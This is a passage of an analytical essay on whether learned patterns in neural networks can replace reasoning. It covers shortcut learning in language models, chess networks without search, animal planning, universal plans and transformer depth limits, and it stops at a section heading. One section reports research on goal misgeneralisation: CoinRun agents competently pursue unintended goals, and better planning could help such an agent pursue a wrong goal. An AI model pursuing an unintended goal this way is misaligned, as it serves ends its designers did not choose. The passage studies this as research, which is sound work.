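Each network in these experiments learned one small task. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how large language models solve problems with several steps, and describes two kinds of shortcut the models use when they don't write out their working.

One statistical shortcut is the factual shortcut, a direct link between the subject of a question and its answer. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model could identify France and then recall its capital. But "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" appear together so often that it could answer without identifying France. According to Pan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the intermediate item internally when they work through such questions, but not when they use a direct link. Without these direct links, performance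 fell by nearly a factor of three.

Pan and colleagues take this to mean that much of the apparent reasoning was an illusion. The drop supports that for the models and questions tested, but the models still answered some questions without the links. A direct link can also be perfectly reliable while the facts stay the same. It fails when a fact is changed, for example when someone asks the model to suppose that the tower has moved to Rome.

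The other kind relies on surface patterns. Pan and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how models do arithmetic without writing out the steps. The models often ignored the order of the numbers, which works for addition and multiplication but confuses 7 − 4 with 4 − 7. This was good enough for problems written to a fixed template, where a fixed order could hide the mistake. When the researchers shuffled the statements in each problem, performance collapsed.

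The same rule can therefore be an exact shortcut for sums and a statistical one for subtractions. Models also don't always keep the first rule they learn. The survey also describes work by Guo and colleagues (2025), in which models given irrelevant information guessed whatever looked plausible. After further training, they instead looked up each intermediate item in turn.

### Shortcuts about what to aim for

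All of these shortcuts affect how a machine reaches an answer or a place, but a machine can also learn a shortcut about which goal to pursue. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "capability misgeneralisation" for a policy that acts incompetently in a new kind of situation, and "goal misgeneralisation" for one that competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

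Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

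The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. It had learned to handle new levels, but in training, moving right had always led to the coin, so it never had to distinguish the two goals. The researchers also considered whether it had learned to head for the wall, but further experiments suggested that it had learned to move right.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often, so the number of coins it collects can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, training on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Its baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent beat this by only 3.63%. Even that small advantage might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues had used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would pick up an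 invisible coin by accident, and their agent got the coin more often than that. Both results indicate that the coin had little influence, but they leave some doubt about whether it had any.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept using location as a guide even when they varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner. The habit faded only when the region was quite large.

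They also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, because the training was equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking lines, even if the designers had only one of these in mind.

Langosco and colleagues proposed using only an agent's behaviour to test whether it is still pursuing a goal. Their test compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. The agent may be trying to maximise some reward, or it may be running a fixed program without trying to maximise anything. The researchers average over many possible rewards to get *p*_agt(τ), the probability of the path under the first explanation, and over many possible programs to get *p*_dev(τ), its probability under the second. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the intended reward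 is low but, on average, *p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ).

By the behavioural definition of goal pursuit, the CoinRun agent fails if the observer names the coin as the outcome and largely succeeds if the observer names the end of the level. Missing the coin therefore doesn't show that the agent couldn't pursue goals in unseen situations. It also doesn't show whether the agent reasoned, since a simple tendency to move right and a plan to reach the end could produce the same run.

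Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily correct a mistaken goal. If the mail room was always at the end of the corridor in training, the delivery robot might learn to head for the end of the corridor and search its map carefully for the quickest way there. It would be using reasoning to reach a destination set by a statistical shortcut. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes this point about agents that plan with a model. Better predictions from the model should make such an agent less likely to act incompetently, but if its goal is wrong, they could also help it pursue that goal more effectively.

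### Whether rules and statistics are opposites

The term "statistical shortcut" suggests a contrast with following rules, which usually means working with separate symbols in a definite structure, as in algebra or grammar. Neural networks hold information as long lists of numbers, with no obvious structure of this kind. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, investigated whether those lists have such a structure anyway.

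If a network represented a sentence by adding up one list of numbers per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. A network can avoid this by combining each word with its role, such as subject or object, before adding. The researchers' formula for the whole representation is

*W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*,

where *fᵢ* is the list for a word or other item and *rᵢ* is the list for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, while *W* and *b* rescale and shift the result.

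McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal representations of several small networks and seven large language models. When they replaced each network's own representation with the formula's output, the network's behaviour changed little, if at all. In the model they studied most closely, GPT-OSS-20b, this held for arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста*, a Russian news report on the study, gives the largest difference as 2.36%, in arithmetic.

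The researchers could also edit the structure. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, and the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The Insider reports that such edits worked about 90% of the time on average, and that the researchers think networks only approximate symbolic systems.

Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports that McCoy compares this to a pointillist painting, where only dots are visible up close but patterns appear from further away. If the comparison is right, rules and statistics may not be competing explanations, because a rich enough set of statistics may amount to rule-like processing.

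The study supports part of this view by showing that training on data can produce representations with a rule-like structure, and that the networks use them. But a network could record who helped whom without working out what would follow, so the result doesn't show that the networks reason. The structure may also have limits. The formula worked for combinations of word and role that the researchers left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, which shows that the networks encode roles systematically. But the language models had presumably been trained on many sentences about what scientists did, so the result doesn't show how they would handle a combination that was new to them.

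Nonsense words come closer to testing that. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in passages with random strings and asked language models to recover the meaning. In one case, a model rendered "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". A model can't look up "zawk", so it has to use the grammar and the surrounding text. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call this pattern matching, but the patterns include the roles words play in sentences, which still hold when the words are new.

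## The argument that learned patterns are enough

The case for learned patterns has four premises:

1. Behaviour alone settles whether a system is pursuing a goal.
2. A policy learned from data can choose good actions in situations absent from training.
3. Such a policy doesn't reason when it chooses.
4. What holds in the cases researchers have studied holds more widely.

If the first three premises are true, at least one machine pursues a goal in unseen situations without reasoning. A thermostat does this in a small way. For harder tasks, much of the best evidence comes from chess, long a standard example of a task that requires thinking ahead. The fourth premise extends the conclusion from chess to other tasks.

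Apart from the dispute over definitions, the main objection to the first premise is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. The CoinRun agent seemed to be pursuing coins until researchers moved them. But moving the coins was also a test of behaviour, so the premise seems to hold as long as each claim of success states which changes the system handled.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a network could play chess without searching. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a chess website, and used the chess program Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched through possible continuations for a twentieth of a second to make each estimate. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish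 about 24 years to compute.

The researchers then trained transformers to predict the values. The largest had 270 million adjustable numbers. Its input is a text description of the board followed by one possible move. The range from 0% to 100% is split into 128 equal bins, and the network gives a probability to each bin. The estimated chance of winning with move *a* in position *s* is the average

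*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *pᵢ zᵢ*,

where *zᵢ* is the chance of winning that bin *i* stands for, and *pᵢ* is the probability the network gives to that bin. If the network is evenly split between 60% and 70% for a knight move, the move scores 65%. The program scores every legal move in this way, usually about 30 of them, and plays the one with the highest score. It never tries out the opponent's replies.

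The network can't be playing from memory, because chess has far too many positions to store and almost every game soon reaches new ones. In a sample of later games, 14.7% of the positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves. The researchers also tested the network on 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in the training data. The largest network found every move of the solution in 95.4% of the puzzles.

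The network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on. The two groups also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes. Strong players who reviewed the games found that most losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder, the kind of mistake a short search is good at catching.

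The network also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. Every forced checkmate had the same training value, 100%, whether it took two moves or ten. The network also didn't receive its earlier moves as input, so it could start on one winning plan, switch to another and end up with a draw. To fix this, the researchers had the program check with Stockfish when the network scored its five best moves all above 99%. If Stockfish confirmed the assessment, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The network therefore earned its Lichess ratings with some help from search, though only in positions that were already overwhelmingly good.

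The main result still holds. The network chose good moves in a huge number of positions it had never seen, in most of them without help from a search program. But these positions came from ordinary chess games, so they were new instances, the lowest level of novelty.

### Unfamiliar boards and new games

Chess960 uses the normal rules but shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on it against other programs on Lichess, where its rating was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. They concluded that the change was too great for their models.

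Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár tested this more thoroughly in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). They trained their own network of about 270 million parameters on Stockfish's best move in each position, without the values of the other moves. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Nothing forced the network to play legally, so the researchers could check separately whether it followed the rules and whether it played well.

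| Boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Extreme boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network almost always followed the rules. On the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were with pinned pieces, which can't move because that would expose their own king. To rule out such a move explicitly, a program has to consider the position after it. The network made an illegal move on only four of the 342 boards with a pinned piece.

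The quality of its moves is harder to judge. Most puzzles have only one good move, so a move that differs from Stockfish's is usually a mistake. A starting position has several good moves. On the shuffled starting positions, the network chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves 88.8% of the time, but this is a weak test because there are at most 20 legal moves. On the extreme boards, it chose one of the top ten only 13.8% of the time. White has so many pieces on these boards that other moves may also win, but it still looks as if the network had learned how the pieces move but little about how to use them well.

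Full games gave a clearer result. The researchers held tournaments between the network and five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In ordinary chess, the network came third of six, with 61% of the points. In Chess960 it came fifth, with 36%, even though a full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. Against people and programs on Lichess, however, it was rated 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of familiar patterns when the pieces are shuffled, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

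The hardest test was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network came last, with 15% of the points. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black (the paper's text gives 76 for Black, but that is the total for both colours). The network received no information about Black's new goal. It may have done better as Black because capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess too, so the patterns it had already learned still worked.

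Standard Stockfish couldn't play Horde, because it is built to seek checkmate and White has no king. The researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version with built-in support for chess variants. So search lets a machine pursue a new goal only if someone can specify the goal.

These tests used a much weaker player than the one rated 2895, so the stronger player might not show the larger failures. But Ruoss and colleagues' own Chess960 result supports the same conclusion. The second premise is well supported for new positions in ordinary chess. Whether it holds for shuffled starts depends on how well the machine has to play, and in Horde the network did badly by any reasonable standard.

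### What search adds

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero are chess programs that learned by playing against themselves. Both have a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates how good a position is. When they search, they repeatedly follow promising lines of play, evaluate where each leads, and use the results to choose a move. The same networks can also play without search, so researchers can measure what search contributes.

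In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero's policy network alone was rated 1777. Its value network, used to compare the positions after each legal move, was rated 1992. With 400 rounds of search for each move, AlphaZero was rated 2470. By the usual formula for chess ratings, the version with search should take about 98% of the points against the policy network alone. Leela's corresponding ratings were 2292, 2418 and 2858.

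Search helped both programs a great deal, but Leela's value network, with only one move of lookahead, came within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero with full search and solved slightly more puzzles (95.9% against 95.6%). A good enough learned evaluation can make up for a lot of missing search. The strongest possible play still requires both learned evaluation and search, but a program can pursue a goal without playing at that level.

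Learned judgement is sometimes even more accurate than search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives the example of a fortress, a position in which the stronger side can't break through the weaker side's defence. The chess engine Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated the game as almost certainly won for the stronger side. The researchers' network rated it 76.3% likely to be a draw, and the game was drawn. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a strength, so it is little evidence of how often this happens.

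Outside chess, search often adds less. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studied MuZero, a system that learns its own model of a task and searches in it. The eight tasks included two Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a small board and the control of simulated bodies. On a scale where an untrained policy scores 0% and the full system scores 100%, agents that searched during training but not when tested had a median score of 90.3%. Search at test time was crucial only for Go and for Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing a jointed pendulum upright.

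They also tested whether search helps in new situations, using a simplified version of Pac-Man. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes had to play in mazes of a different kind. Searching with the learned model helped only very slightly, and a lot of search made the agents play worse, because the model's errors built up along each imagined path. Searching with a perfect simulator of the game helped more, but the agents' scores still levelled off well below what they would have reached by training on the new mazes.

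Search did so little because it also depended on learned patterns. The agent couldn't follow every path to the end of the game, so it used learned estimates to choose which paths to explore and judge how promising they were. When the researchers made it examine every move evenly instead of following its policy's suggestions, its performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. The learned estimates were unreliable for moves the agent rarely made. Hamrick and colleagues point out that search won't work well in a new setting if the policy and estimates don't carry over to it. If they do carry over, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

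This is a good reply to the idea that machines handle new situations by reasoning. It applies less to short problems, which a machine can search to the end without needing estimates. Hamrick and colleagues also suspect that many popular test environments, perhaps including Sokoban, don't require much sophisticated reasoning. If so, search may have helped so little partly because the tests were easy.

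### Whether the network reasons after all

The third premise is that a searchless policy doesn't reason. The easiest objection is that Ruoss and colleagues' program does look one move ahead, because it scores each possible move by a consequence, how likely the move is to lead to a win. Another version generated the position after each legal move and scored that, which is even more clearly a one-move search.

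A policy network takes in the board once and names a move, without comparing the positions that different moves lead to. Monroe and Chalmers trained one with 243 million adjustable numbers. It solved 93.5% of the puzzles, matching the score they measured for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network. Its rating of 2347 was higher than that network's, and it used about a thirtieth of the computation. When they used their network to compare the positions after each legal move instead, its rating rose only to 2385. So strong play doesn't depend on comparing the results of moves one by one.

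A harder objection is that the search might be happening inside the network. Each layer of a transformer can build on the previous layer's output, and Ruoss and colleagues note that deeper networks might use this to carry out more steps of a search. They compared small networks with the same total size but different numbers of layers. Those with two or four layers solved around half of the puzzles or fewer, while those with eight or more solved about 80%. This result is consistent with a network working through moves in stages, but extra layers can also help a network recognise more complicated patterns, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. Other researchers have since reported signs of look-ahead inside a chess network.

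The word "searchless" is therefore accurate only in that nobody wrote a search program for these networks. It doesn't describe what training produced, so the third premise is the weakest part of the argument from chess. The success that supports the second premise would be just as impressive if the network had learned to reason internally.

### The teacher's reasoning

All 15.3 billion training values came from Stockfish, a program that searches, so a critic can say that even if the network doesn't reason, it only reuses reasoning that Stockfish did earlier. Ruoss and colleagues more or less accept this in their title, where "amortized planning" means doing the planning once, in training, and using the results for all later decisions.

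A defender can reply that Stockfish never analysed most of the positions in which the network has to move, so the network can't be repeating stored evaluations and must choose those moves itself. Similarly, a person who has studied thousands of a master's evaluations may learn to judge a position at a glance, and it would be odd to say that she was calculating just because the master had. If the question is what a machine must do when it acts, its training history doesn't matter.

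That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the machine could have acquired such a policy if nothing had reasoned during training. The strongest chess systems all relied on search at some stage. Monroe and Chalmers trained their network on 500 million games played by an older network that searched about 600 positions per move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in MuZero, search produces better training targets, and training improves later searches.

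Hamrick and colleagues measured how much search helps MuZero agents during training and during testing. Agents trained with a version that looked only one step ahead had a median score of 46.7%. Agents trained with full search scored 90.3% when tested without it, and allowing search during the test as well added the remaining 9.7 points. So search contributed far more by producing a good policy in training than by choosing moves during the test.

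Training doesn't always need a deep search. Agents that looked only two steps ahead in training still learned to play Sokoban and Go reasonably well. Guez and colleagues' network learned Sokoban with no search program to copy, though it may have developed something like planning internally. More reasoning by the teacher doesn't always help either. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to work out each move value, a small network trained on the results solved no more puzzles than before (83.3% against 84.0%).

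GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older language model, is a different kind of partial exception because it learned from text rather than from Stockfish's values. It was rated 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. But the chess games in its training text presumably came from players who had thought about their moves, so the data may still reflect reasoning.

A narrower version of the argument still holds after this objection. A machine may not need to reason when it acts, provided that the actions that succeed were already worked out in its past, for example by a search program, by a human player or through a very long period of trial and error.

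### Ravens, apes and learned value

Researchers can also test the argument on animals, which aren't taught by a search program. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to get food by dropping a stone into a device or handing a bottle cap to a person. The birds then usually chose the useful object over three useless ones, even when they couldn't use it until 15 minutes or 17 hours later. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call had reported similar results in 2006 with bonobos and orangutans that saved tools. Both teams concluded that the animals were planning.

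Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a model that can't imagine the future. It keeps two kinds of value. One, *v*, is the value of responding to something in a certain way, such as taking a stone on seeing it. The other, *w*, is the value of the thing itself. Suppose an animal sees *S*, does *B* and then meets *S′*. The values change by

Δ*v*(*S* → *B*) = *α* [*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *v*(*S* → *B*)]

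Δ*w*(*S*) = *α* [*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *w*(*S*)],

where *u* is an inborn value, such as that of food, and *α* is the speed of learning. The simulated animal usually chooses the response with the highest *v*, but sometimes tries others.

Lind sets the value of food at 6 and *α* at 0.2. If the feeding device starts with no value, its value rises by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 the first time a raven uses it and gets food. The next time the raven takes a stone to the device, the stone gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 before any food appears. With practice, the value of the food spreads back to the stone. The raven then picks the stone because the stone has become valuable, without representing the device or the food at that moment.

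The simulated animals chose the useful objects well above chance. They did better with the ravens' training than with the apes', just as the real ravens did better than the real apes. The ravens had more practice and had already learned that the other objects were useless. Ravens also passed up a small immediate reward for the tool, which looks like self-control. The model did this too, because the tool had become worth more than the small reward. A simpler model without *w* failed, since taking a tool never produces food straight away.

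The model underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone. It also overestimated how often two new apes would bring back the tool in a control experiment, where they found food if they returned with the tool but didn't have to use it. They brought it only twice in 16 trials. Lind concludes only that associative learning can't be ruled out as a full explanation of these studies. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a separate study of apes that saved objects to trade for food, similarly concedes that the apes may have chosen the object because it had so often led to a reward.

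Experiments with New Caledonian crows are harder to explain in this way. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, the birds watched someone set up a device and later chose an object for it. Three of the four crows tested changed their choice depending on which device they had seen. A fixed value for each object can't produce this. An associative model could, if it stored a memory of the device and had learned a separate value for each pairing of device and object, but that is more than Lind's simulations included. The sample was also very small, since only four of the nine birds passed the initial training.

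*New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* describes tasks in which crows had to use one tool to get another, then use the second to get food. Each stage was out of sight of the others, so that what a bird saw at one stage couldn't simply prompt the next. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* argues that birds have cognitive mechanisms besides associative learning. One piece of evidence is that chicks with no relevant experience can go round a barrier by first moving away from what they want. But such an inborn mechanism need not be reasoning either.

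Evidence from birds that store food is mixed. According to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, scrub jays seemed to store food where they expected to get none the next morning, but the result didn't replicate in Canada jays. Lind's model doesn't cover food-storing species, whose behaviour may depend on specialised inherited abilities.

The simulations support the argument in one important respect. Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning by behaviour, as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn tendency. Lind's model meets that definition without representing any future event. But the ravens were choosing objects that had repeatedly brought them food, and the main novelty was the wait. The simulations therefore show that learned patterns can guide choices across a delay within a familiar sequence, not that they can handle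 a new goal or new rules.

### How far the conclusion extends

Chess is a better basis for a general claim than it might seem. Kirsh expected present cues to fall short in tasks with irreversible effects, and in chess a careless move can lose the game twenty moves later. If the networks really don't reason internally, then the later effects of a move are often visible in the current position to a player with enough training, and Kirsh's limit would be less restrictive than it sounds.

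But chess has other features that suit learned patterns. Almost everything that matters is visible on the board, the rules stay fixed, and Stockfish can supply as many training examples as computing time allows. A delivery robot has none of these advantages. It can't see a locked door round the corner, and no program can accurately label 15 billion decisions in office corridors. The number of examples made a large difference even in chess. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on 10,000 games instead of 10 million, their larger networks began to get better at the training examples but worse at new positions.

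Chess also lets a player claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, which the board alone doesn't show. The networks in both studies saw only the current position, so they couldn't tell when this was about to happen. Mészáros and colleagues' network drew 41% of its fastest games on Lichess, and they report that opponents could easily force a draw by repetition. Giving the network a record of earlier positions might solve this without any reasoning, though someone first has to notice what information is missing.

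Defenders of patterns can answer most of the failures in a similar way, by training the network on the games it plays badly, such as Horde or Chess960 with its shuffled boards. This would probably work, but those games would then no longer be unseen. To defend the fourth premise, they need to show that training on some kinds of change prepares a network for other kinds, which the chess experiments didn't test.

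## The argument that learned patterns run out

A better-trained network might succeed on the unfamiliar boards where the chess networks failed, so showing that learned patterns must fail would take an argument about any machine with realistic limits on memory and time. Researchers have based such arguments on how many situations a machine would need responses for, how many steps it can take before it has to respond, and how little it may know about the rules of a new situation.

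### A response for every situation

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a "universal plan" that specifies a robot's reaction to each situation it might face on the way to a goal. A classical planner such as STRIPS works out one sequence of actions from a given start, and that sequence may become useless if someone interferes. A program draws up a universal plan in advance from the goal alone, and the robot then checks its situation and does what the plan prescribes.

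Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) objected that such a plan would generally be too large to store. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, so an entry cannot be "stop and think". He assumed that the robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors, that every combination of readings can occur, and that the readings determine the right action. The plan then has to cover 2ⁿ situations. Ten sensors give 1,024 situations, but 100 sensors give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine filling in a billion entries per second would need about 40 trillion years to complete the plan.

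A circuit of simple logic gates can sometimes replace a table, so Ginsberg also needed to show that most plans have no small circuit. He did this by counting. If the robot only has to decide whether or not to act, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans: 16 for two sensors, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. The number of circuits with *g* gates is at most

16^*g* (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1),

because each gate is one of 16 types, and each of the 2*g* + 1 connections comes from one of *g* + *n* signals. This number grows far more slowly than the number of plans, so there aren't enough small circuits to go round. For 100 sensors, the formula implies that nearly all plans need more than 10²⁷ gates.

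### When the table can shrink

The count includes every possible plan, even those in which the right action has no sensible relation to the situation. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same reasoning would make vision impossible, because the number of possible images also grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because real images have structure, and he expected everyday activity to have structure too.

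Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Chapman responded with Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day. It could copy a stack of blocks in a scene with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and its central circuit had only 152 gates.

Blockhead keeps a few markers, each pointing to one place in the scene, and never records the whole arrangement. It moves one marker to the bottom block of the stack it is copying and another to a block with the same letter. If there are blocks on top of that one, it moves them to the table without reading their letters. It then puts the block in place, moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process. The same few responses work for every arrangement because most differences between arrangements don't matter.

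Chapman had worked out this procedure himself, whereas a learned policy has to find one through training. Training can find compact rules for a hard task, as the chess networks show. But Ginsberg doubted that most tasks have enough structure for such rules. He imagined trying to stack blocks while a baby keeps moving them. He might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could even depend on whose baby it is.

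They were closer on practical matters than this suggests. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended storing reactions for whole classes of situations, which uses more memory but saves time. Ginsberg did not dispute that a designer could prepare a robot for all the reasonably likely situations, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones", but he argued that when something less likely happened, the robot would have to make a new plan or accept the limits of its design. His rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), distinguished plans that cover every situation from stores of earlier planning that cover only some. A network trained on Stockfish's judgements is more like a store of earlier planning, except that it also responds to positions Stockfish never examined.

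In 1996, Jonsson and Backstrom's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* gave a more exact answer to when a universal plan can be small. Their hard case is like this puzzle. A building has 100 switches, and each locks once it is set to up or down. A robot has to open every door on a list, and each door opens only if at least one of three particular switches is in the right position. The list changes from building to building. A wrong setting early on may make it impossible to open some door much later.

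Jonsson and Backstrom proved that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no rule for choosing the next action can be small, fast and always successful on problems like this. Small and fast mean that the rule's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This result is stronger than Ginsberg's count because it applies to a structured family of problems and to every possible way of compressing the table.

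A rule can be fast if it is allowed to be huge, because a robot can find the entry for its situation in a table of 2¹⁰⁰ situations by asking 100 yes-or-no questions. A small rule is enough if it is allowed to be slow, since a short planning program can work out a whole plan before each action. The rule can be both small and fast if there is a fast method for finding the shortest plan. Such methods exist for finding a route on a map, so the delivery robot doesn't need to store a response for each of the 2⁶⁰ arrangements of its doors.

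But the compact rule in that example is a route planner, and its planning counts as reasoning under the working definition. Compressing the table may therefore bring back the reasoning that the table was supposed to replace. Ginsberg noticed a similar problem in a design that let a robot's perception system process its input without limit. The system might do all the planning itself and then output, "Take action 1 now."

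So the argument from size rules out literal tables and, if the conjecture is true, any quick rule that never fails on the hardest problems. It doesn't rule out a learned pattern that is right nearly all the time.

### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Even a short rule may take more steps to apply than a machine can perform before it responds. In a transformer, a calculation that depends on another's result usually has to happen in a later layer, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input.

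Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E. Swapping the first two gives B A C D E, and swapping the second and third then gives B C A D E. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives C A B D E. Because the order of the swaps matters, a network can't find the final arrangement by counting how often each swap occurred, though it could find a position in a circular corridor by adding up the moves. The obvious method is to update the arrangement after each swap, but this takes one step per swap, and each step depends on the one before.

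Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied this problem with general rearrangements of five items. Assuming an unproven conjecture, they proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't solve it for every length of input if it answers directly. It can if it writes an intermediate result for each rearrangement. Each result becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the calculation can continue from there with all the layers available again.

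Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can do. For an input of length *n*, about log *n* steps add very little, and they found no specific reasoning problem where so few would help. About *n* steps are enough to track the cups, and about *n*² are enough to tell whether a series of one-way links leads from one place to another. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as a fixed power of *n*. These positive results use a slightly modified transformer, and they show that suitable settings exist, not that training would find them.

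The conjecture is that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if their gates can take a majority vote over many inputs. NC¹ allows only gates with two inputs, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if a TC⁰ circuit could do it, the two classes would be the same. Most researchers expect them to differ, but nobody has proved it.

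Even if the conjecture is true, these theorems imply only that a fixed-depth network must get at least one long sequence wrong, and that could be one sequence in a billion. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also covers typical cases, by examining the highest average accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit could achieve. It restricts the problem to the 60 orders of the cups that an even number of swaps can produce. For long random sequences, the highest possible accuracy falls to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. This result also depends on the conjecture, since proving it unconditionally would prove that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. For other tasks, the limit could be close to 100%, and for most practical goals nobody knows what it is.

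Experiments with small transformers show the same pattern. Li and colleagues found that without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five items. This was true even when training supplied the correct intermediate results as targets. He and colleagues also trained networks on the correct order after every rearrangement. Two-layer networks could follow about 8 rearrangements in a single pass, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Networks that learned to write out each order solved every length tested, up to 128.

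*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer can track the result of a series of rearrangements if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The pairwise merging that Liu and colleagues described, for example, combines a million rearrangements into one in 20 rounds. A network with dozens of layers may therefore have enough depth for most tasks that people would give it, if training can find the right solution.

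A model with enough layers to do a task in one pass often doesn't learn to do it that way. He and colleagues gave the 60-order problem in words to Qwen3 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the models didn't write out their steps, they were right at most 3% of the time, even with only four rearrangements. They did equally badly on two similar problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. He and colleagues present these results as agreeing with their theory, but a lack of depth can't explain them, since two layers were enough for eight rearrangements after suitable training. The Qwen3 models apparently hadn't learned to do the task in one pass.

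A network that merged rearrangements internally would probably be reasoning under the working definition, even if it wrote nothing down. The argument from depth is therefore a good reason to think that some tasks require connected steps, but not that those steps must be in words.

### Getting the steps from the world

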